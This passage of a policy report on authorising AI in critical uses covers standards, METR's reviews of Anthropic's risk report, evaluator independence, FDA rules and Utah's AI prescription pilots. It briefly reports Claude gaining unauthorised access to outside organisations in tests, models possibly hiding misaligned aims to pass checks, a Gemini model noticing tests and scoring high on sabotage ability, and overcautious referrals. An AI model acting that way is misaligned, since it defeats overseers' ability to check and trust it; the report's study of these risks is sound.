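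Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024) recommends trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that can block dangerous actions. Engineers of critical systems expect to understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They concede that these components often need AI themselves to perceive what is going on. In ambulance dispatch, for example, a simple program can reject an outdated vehicle position, but it can't recognise that a caller's "snoring" husband is in cardiac arrest. For that, the authority has to rely on measurements of the model or insist that a person listens too.

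### What technical standards add

Without standards, every applicant chooses its own way to measure missed emergencies, and the authority can't compare the results. Most existing AI standards don't solve this problem because they don't specify the result a product must achieve.

The best-known AI management standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the organisation. Because the standard sets no maximum error rate, a certified company could sell a dispatch system that missed half of all cardiac arrests. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025, and in 2026 its model Claude still gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Certifying a management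 process can't rule out such incidents, but it is useful, mainly because a company that keeps good records is much easier to assess.

A performance standard would certify a result. Automated defibrillators, which decide whether to give a patient an electric shock, have had one for decades. In 1997, specialists writing for the American Heart Association recommended that these devices detect more than 90% of cases of the main shockable rhythm, tested on at least 200 recordings, and withhold the shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms, tested on at least 100. Any manufacturer can run that test, and a buyer can understand the result.

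A similar standard for ambulance dispatch could specify a set of recorded calls, each paired with the diagnosis from hospital records, and the maximum share of cardiac arrests that a system may miss. Somebody would have to keep the recordings secret and replace them regularly so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers.

The European Union is the furthest along in writing AI standards into law, but it is far behind schedule. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. To save time, the bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN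 and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If they skip the vote, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next edition.

Only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, was in place by October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission published its reference. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's importance in announcing that it "changes everything", because it covers quality management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company organises its work, though companies that follow it gain a legal presumption that they meet Article 17 of the AI Act.

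The Commission also asked for standards on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. None was ready. The draft on cybersecurity reached public consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its planned publication date as 12 January 2027. The committee responsible has 18 published standards and 35 under development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The published standards include one on the competence that professional AI ethicists need, but none yet on the accuracy of AI systems.

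Even a finished accuracy standard may not give regulators the figure they need, because a standard for every sector can hardly set one figure for both ambulance dispatch and CV sorting. Sector regulators will probably have to set the performance limits themselves. They should also look closely at who drafts the methods. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had pressed the Commission about transparency in the standards bodies and the mix of experts on the AI committee. Skipping the final vote removes one of the few chances for outsiders to object.

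### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company writes its own safety case to get permission, so it has an incentive to overlook doubts. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser failed to check their work properly.

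Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the closest thing to a public safety case for a leading AI company. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) contains eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't detected is "very unlikely". It rests on four sub-claims about earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the current models' training, and tests of those models. Anthropic rates each of the four only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

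Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would fail for different reasons. For example, a model family that was good at hiding its aims could have passed both the checks on earlier models and the tests of the current ones. The same report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and no regulator should count that review as independent.

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's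 methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An approval based on a system's lack of ability will not stay valid for long, because the next model will be more capable. An authority that grants approval on this basis should let it lapse as soon as the provider replaces the model. The provider would then have to show that its safeguards work.

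In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether AI could take over research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small survey of staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. An authority that receives such a case should send it back even if it believes the system is safe, because the company will probably use the same reasoning for its next model, when the conclusion may be wrong.

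### Access, pay and the right to publish

The October review was fairly light. METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much more access for this assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only disclose the redactions and describe the gaps.

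The redactions mattered because the private evidence was close to an important threshold. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

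Anthropic argues that publishing the details could help competitors go faster. That is a real danger, possibly to the public as well as to Anthropic. But if the details are withheld, readers have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offered outside assessors new terms in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. OpenAI says it has given outside teams early versions of its models to test since GPT-4. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

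| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Include SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Less than METR's | Within a scope agreed with each one |
| Publication | No company veto | More limited rights | Independent |
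| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | More than over METR's | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms give METR the broader view, which helps because an assessor often doesn't know beforehand which document matters. OpenAI's terms spread the work among organisations with different skills, so one assessor's gaps in expertise matter less. An agreed scope is the greater weakness for a regulator, because a company could leave out the work that most needs attention. Both companies grant the access themselves and can presumably withdraw it.

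Access is of little use to assessors who can't interpret what they see. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made this point about Anthropic's announcement and also called for repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Assessors also need to publish their doubts about their results. Apollo Research found much less misbehaviour in Google's Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier models, but warned that it was less confident in this finding because the model frequently remarked on being tested. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage research, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of that ability.

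Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people in that position, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is much harder to answer than the one about independence. Gyges describes METR's ties fairly, but METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and people who understand these models well enough to assess them will often know the people who build them.

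Evaluators' financial ties raise a similar problem. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Accenture, however, formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. A financial auditor with such an interest in a client's product would probably have to give up either the audit or the partnership, though the interest doesn't prove that Accenture's findings will be biased.

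### What a statute would have to add

A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that agree to it. Four developers took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. A statute could permit any critical use only with an accepted safety case and an independent assessor's report, whoever built the model. It would also need to give assessors a right of access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the findings. That right should include running the system. When METR studied Anthropic's research, it worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

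The authority should choose the assessor and pay it from a fee on all applicants, so that a company can't pick a lenient one. Assessors should have no shares in the applicant and no other business with it. Few people are qualified, and strict rules will shrink the supply further, so a small country might have to borrow assessors from abroad or let an assessor review a company that used to employ one of its staff, once some years have passed.

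Publishing the assessor's report requires a compromise between openness and confidentiality. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they keep most of what they find confidential, which makes banks more willing to be frank. A legislature could give the authority the full report and the public a redacted one. The company would propose redactions, the authority would decide on them, and the public version would have to state which conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

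*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a strong reason to publish as much as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Assessors should therefore investigate like scientists and publish their evidence, so that other companies can copy what works and outsiders can judge the assessors. This argument fits the risk of losing control better than ambulance dispatch, where the claim is precise and can be checked against hospital records. An authority could demand verification of error rates now, and commission open-ended research on the dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

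Neither company's announcement deals with the organisations that use the models. An assessor based at Anthropic can read training records without learning how a dispatch centre connects Claude to its vehicle tracker. The statute would also have to give assessors access to the ambulance service's call recordings and patient outcomes, under strict privacy rules, because those records show which callers the system failed.

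## Authorising in stages: AI in medicine

A safety case and an assessor's report still leave doubt about how a system will behave with real patients, so an authority may prefer to grant permission in stages. People check the system's first cases, and it gets more freedom as evidence accumulates. In the United States, this approach has to fit a division of powers in which the FDA decides which medical products companies may sell and the states decide who may practise medicine. A system that prescribes drugs by itself raises both questions.

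### Which software the FDA regulates

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device goes through a separate review, and devices in the highest-risk class usually need clinical trials.

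In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

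The last condition is difficult for a general model to meet because its explanations of its own recommendations can be unreliable. If there is time, a doctor could still check the recommendation against the patient's records and published guidelines, which may be enough. A system that renews prescriptions by itself doesn't qualify for the exemption because no professional reviews its recommendations. But a general chatbot can stay outside device law if its provider doesn't offer it for medical use, much as in Europe.

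### An eye test that needs no doctor

The FDA first authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis by itself in April 2018. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in 12 months.

In the trial behind the decision, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developer could not change the software during the trial. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results.

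Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%, against a goal of 85%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%, against a goal of 82.5%). Because the detection rate was based on only 198 people, the true rate could still have been as low as about 82%.

The software missed one diseased patient in eight. That was tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients would have another test within a year, and many people with diabetes never get an eye examination. The trial was convincing because researchers tested the software on one question, with defined patients and a specified camera, and compared it with a better method than an ordinary doctor's opinion. A general model that treats any patient has none of these advantages.

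### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

No medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices, hoping the result could be a model for other countries.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to do something, to acting by itself. The other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. A system that renews an acne cream and a system that renews a blood thinner are equally independent, but only a mistake with the blood thinner is likely to kill a patient. A single product could do both, so a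 regulator would have to rate each use separately.

The FDA suggests evaluating these devices before release with a "competency assessment", which the law firm Katten describes as modelled on the training of doctors. The developer would run benchmark tests without patients and then confirm the results in clinical use. After release, the manufacturer might have to monitor both the product and the general model it is built on.

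The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for faults that only appear in use, such as trouble with an unusual laboratory format. But monitoring detects faults through the harm they do to patients, so the exchange is acceptable only if few patients use the system at first and the harm is reversible.

The paper proposes voluntary "master files" for companies that build on someone else's model. A laboratory could send the FDA information about its model, and device makers could refer to it with the laboratory's permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Master files would save repeated paperwork, but a laboratory could decline to submit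 one, and the file would contain the laboratory's own account of its model, not independent test results.

The paper poses 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. It doesn't settle which software is a device, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the two scales relate to the three existing classes. It isn't even draft guidance. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later, so formal rules for generative AI could also take years.

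### What doctors, businesses and critics of the FDA want

The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That is close to the FDA's own position, and the harder disagreements are about how to measure risk and competence.

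The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Otherwise, two companies could describe similar products slightly differently, and one could face a much heavier burden as a result. The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm when a system sends too many patients to a doctor, as well as when it sends too few. Both requests are sensible, and a regulator would also need objective criteria to treat applicants fairly.

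The Chamber objects more strongly to tests of general "competency". It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to call a doctor, because people could take a pass in a general test to mean that the system has human-like ability. The objection is largely right, given how unevenly AI models perform. But a system can do well on each task and still fail when it combines them, for example by recording a symptom correctly and then ignoring it when choosing a drug. The FDA should therefore test whole consultations as well as separate tasks.

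Other critics doubt that the FDA has the necessary power. In 2023 the CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency to withdraw its guidance on decision-support software, arguing that the guidance covered products that Congress had exempted. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies, and in 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated laboratories' own tests as devices. The FDA's page for its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, expressly leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal authority. Congress would do better to grant the FDA explicit power over systems that act as clinicians than to wait for a court to decide.

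The FDA has meanwhile created a way for some devices to reach patients before it authorises them. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, which is linked to a Medicare programme that pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for prior authorisation while they collect data from patients. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

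TEMPO is a limited exception, and a company's selection for the pilot doesn't mean that the FDA has found its device safe. The pilot could produce better evidence than laboratory tests. But a poor device could be hard to withdraw once thousands of patients depend on it, so each company should have a plan for moving its patients to other care.

### The rules Utah suspended for Doctronic

Utah has gone further than the FDA by suspending rules on who may practise medicine. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which an authority suspends or adapts rules for a limited trial. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency responsible for a rule must also agree to suspend it. This check is useful because the office must foster innovation as well as protect the public.

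Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, signed a 12-month agreement with the state in October 2025. The public launch followed in January 2026, when Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the programme as the first of its kind approved by a state. The text of the contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, makes three main concessions:

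- Doctronic's system may authorise a pharmacist to renew a prescription, and the state's licensing division won't treat this as unlicensed practice.
- The system counts as meeting several duties of a telehealth provider if it follows the agreed procedure, and it doesn't have to keep medical records for patients in the usual way.
- The division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

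Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy law and federal law still apply. The concession to doctors is the most questionable one. In its answers to the public, the office emphasises that a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal and that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". Under the Doctronic agreement, however, the doctor may have played no part in the decision and cannot be disciplined for lending their name to it. Having a doctor's name on the renewal helps meet the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner's prescription, but it adds little accountability.

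The system first verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old prescription or pill bottle. It checks the details against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, and Doctronic left out injectable ones.

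### The stages, and what passing them proves

Under the original agreement, a doctor had to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after the system had issued it. After that, they would review a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement named measures such as how often the system agreed with doctors, but it set no thresholds that Doctronic had to meet.

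Utah later set numerical thresholds for other companies to meet. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for patients on long-term treatment. It must refer a patient to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or other warning signs. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one of the new participants, Nolla Health, may write patients' first prescriptions for acne, in a service that starts at $4.99 a month.

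| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew long-term psychiatric drugs | Diagnose less severe acne and prescribe skin treatments |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage, by two doctors |
| Gate | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops, over hundreds of cases |
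| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random monthly samples | At least 10% a month |

Legion's gates prove less than their percentages suggest. Agreement above 98% in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. The method behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate, p:

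P(4 or fewer disagreements in 250 cases) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.6%

The second gate allows nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the true disagreement rate. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass the first gate about 13% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the state could allow only one disagreement in 250 cases, and to show that it is below 1%, only four in 1,000.

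How strictly Nolla's rule about safety stops tests the system depends on who applies. For example, the system has to turn away pregnant patients. If only ten pregnant women applied and it stopped them all, its true rate of missing them could still be as high as 26%. Assessors would have to add test cases for conditions that are rare among real applicants.

The monthly samples are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If five of the system's 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous, a 5% random sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance. Doctors should therefore review all renewals of the riskiest drugs and sample only those of safer drugs.

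Utah has already corrected one weakness in the design. Doctronic could originally have left the first stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind, even if nearly all were for blood pressure. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, so good results with one group no longer count towards moving a more dangerous one to the next stage. The state must still approve the move.

### The first results

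In May 2026, Utah released figures for Doctronic's first five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. Across both groups, doctors agreed with the system about 85% of the time (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

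A second doctor then reviewed the renewals for which the first had wanted more information. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, 97% of all the recommended renewals were considered appropriate by at least one of the two doctors, so the second doctor accepted about two-thirds of the renewals they reviewed.

The 97% figure is too high. A renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it, and no second doctor checked the ones the first had approved, some of which would probably have drawn objections. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. Even at 97%, Doctronic would have failed Legion's first gate.

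After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements as more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team found weaknesses when it attacked the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office also acknowledged that it still lacked robust evidence of benefits.

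Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would help patients whom the system sends to a doctor unnecessarily, but it would also change the system that the doctors had been checking. Unless the state had agreed to the change in advance, Doctronic should have to repeat at least part of the first stage.

### The medical board's call for suspension

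On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. The board had learned of the programme only after it was live. In its view, renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

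The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel it at any time. The reply also noted that the board's role was advisory and invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

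The state was probably right that suspension would have prevented little immediate harm. But the board's objection also applied to the later stages, when no doctor would approve renewals beforehand. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, later raised its own concerns and urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that a state could not safely treat renewal as a low-risk administrative task.

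Sixteen days after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed substantial changes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of drugs the system could renew, and the state has since done so. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum claimed that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it also called for blood tests before the system could renew some of the listed drugs. That suggests the board had found real faults that the first review missed.

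The memorandum also examined whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not conditions such as kidney failure. The office admitted that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and note the reason if they declined.

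The office had a serious argument for this compromise, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care doctor and a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot might help most. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without a doctor's permission or a full record. But an emergency refill is meant to cover a temporary gap, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug repeatedly. It would be better to allow one short renewal without records and require them for the next.

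Relations have since improved. The board now has an AI working group that discusses proposals with the office. Office-approved outside evaluators will also vet the clinical and technical side of new proposals. Utah could have avoided much of the dispute by involving the board before launch.

### Why agreement with doctors is not a patient outcome

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from the information that Doctronic's system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor might approve a blood thinner without knowing that the patient had hit their head. The review would count as agreement even though the patient could bleed to death. Doctors can also share a mistaken habit, such as renewing a drug year after year when the patient no longer needs it, and a system that copied the habit would score well.

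Agreement with doctors can also understate a system's benefits. A system that reaches patients who would otherwise run out of medicine could save lives even though doctors would handle some cases better. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. There is not yet evidence of how many missed doses the pilot prevents.

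The evidence before launch was even less direct. Doctronic's own study compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Utah officials considered the study when they approved the pilot, according to Medical Economics (2026). But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while the pilot covers drugs that people may take for decades.

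A randomised trial would give a much better answer. Researchers could offer AI renewals to half of the eligible patients, leave the rest with their usual care, and compare missed doses, blood pressure, hospital admissions and deaths. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in serious events from 1% to 2%, each group would need roughly 2,300 people. That is far more than the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages, but feasible for a service used across a state. The trial for IDx-DR didn't measure whether patients kept their sight either, but it could at least compare each diagnosis with a better image of the same eye, which isn't possible for a decision to renew a drug.

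### Rules for a permanent regime

A sandbox can test a rule but can't replace it, because the suspension ends with the agreement. Utah limits the first term to 12 months and allows extensions, and the legislature would have to change the law to make AI renewals permanent. A permanent law could keep Utah's gradual approach and add stronger evidence at each stage. For a tool that renews prescriptions, the stages might look like this:

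| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Make recommendations that nobody acts on | Independent doctors with full records find no more than four harmful errors in 1,000 cases |
| Supervised use | Prepare renewals for a doctor to approve | It passes every type of case that it must refer to a doctor, including staged ones |
| Randomised trial | Renew drugs by itself for half of the patients | Patients do no worse than under usual care, within a margin set beforehand |
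| Limited permission | Renew the listed drugs by itself | The authority reviews the results before each extension |

Every group of drugs should pass through these stages separately, because evidence about antihistamines can't justify renewing blood thinners. The authority should choose the reviewers, and two of them should judge each case without seeing the system's recommendation. The authority should publish the number of cases along with the percentages, so that outsiders can judge how strong the evidence is. The system would have to stay the same throughout a stage, apart from changes the authority had approved in advance.

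Staged authorisation must also allow regulators to return an AI to an earlier stage. Utah's rules for its newest pilots are a good model. After a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors must again approve every prescription. The company therefore needs enough doctors on call to take over the whole caseload, which becomes expensive as the service grows. A company that can't afford them should have to limit its number of patients.

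Requiring a randomised trial could delay a useful service by a year or more, and a small company might not be able to pay for it. For low-risk treatments such as acne creams, the authority could waive the trial and rely on reviews by independent doctors. For drugs that can kill, the state could share the cost of the trial, since the public would benefit from the results even if the product failed.

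The law should also settle who decides what. The FDA is better placed to judge whether the product works, and a state medical board to judge whether it may do a doctor's job in that state. A statute could require permission from both, with a deadline for each, so that a company couldn't treat a state's waiver as proof that its product was safe. Each permission should also include a plan for when it ends, because patients who rely on the system will still need prescriptions. The company should have to find them a doctor before the service stops.

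## Making human oversight work

Many rules that allow AI to be used in critical decisions rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In Utah, for example, doctors check a system's first prescriptions. This protects people only if reviewers notice errors, have the power to correct them and don't add more of their own. The law seldom requires anyone to find out whether reviewers meet these conditions.

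### What Article 14 requires

The fullest legal text on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

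- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

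Article 14 mostly binds the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the deployer is free to organise its own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per case. A benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions a day and has 20 reviewers, each working seven and a half hours, has 54 seconds of reviewer time for each decision.

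The two articles also don't define competence, protect a reviewer whose refusals slow the office down, or require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A court might eventually rule that oversight can't be effective without such measurements. Until then, an office could plausibly claim to comply if it has trained staff and a working override button.

### How well people review AI output

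Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. People miss an algorithm's mistakes, and some of their overrides make decisions worse. Such policies can therefore create a false sense of security, since an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who signs off on its decisions. Green said in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that their planned oversight works and get public approval before adopting an algorithm.

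*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI, which could explain this difference. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference to the combination's performance. These experiments predate current models, but the result for more accurate AI has become more relevant as models have improved.

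*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. Article 14 expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but these doctors followed bad advice despite their training.

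Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a good product's would be, so the study shows how people respond to errors rather than how much harm those errors would do in a clinic.

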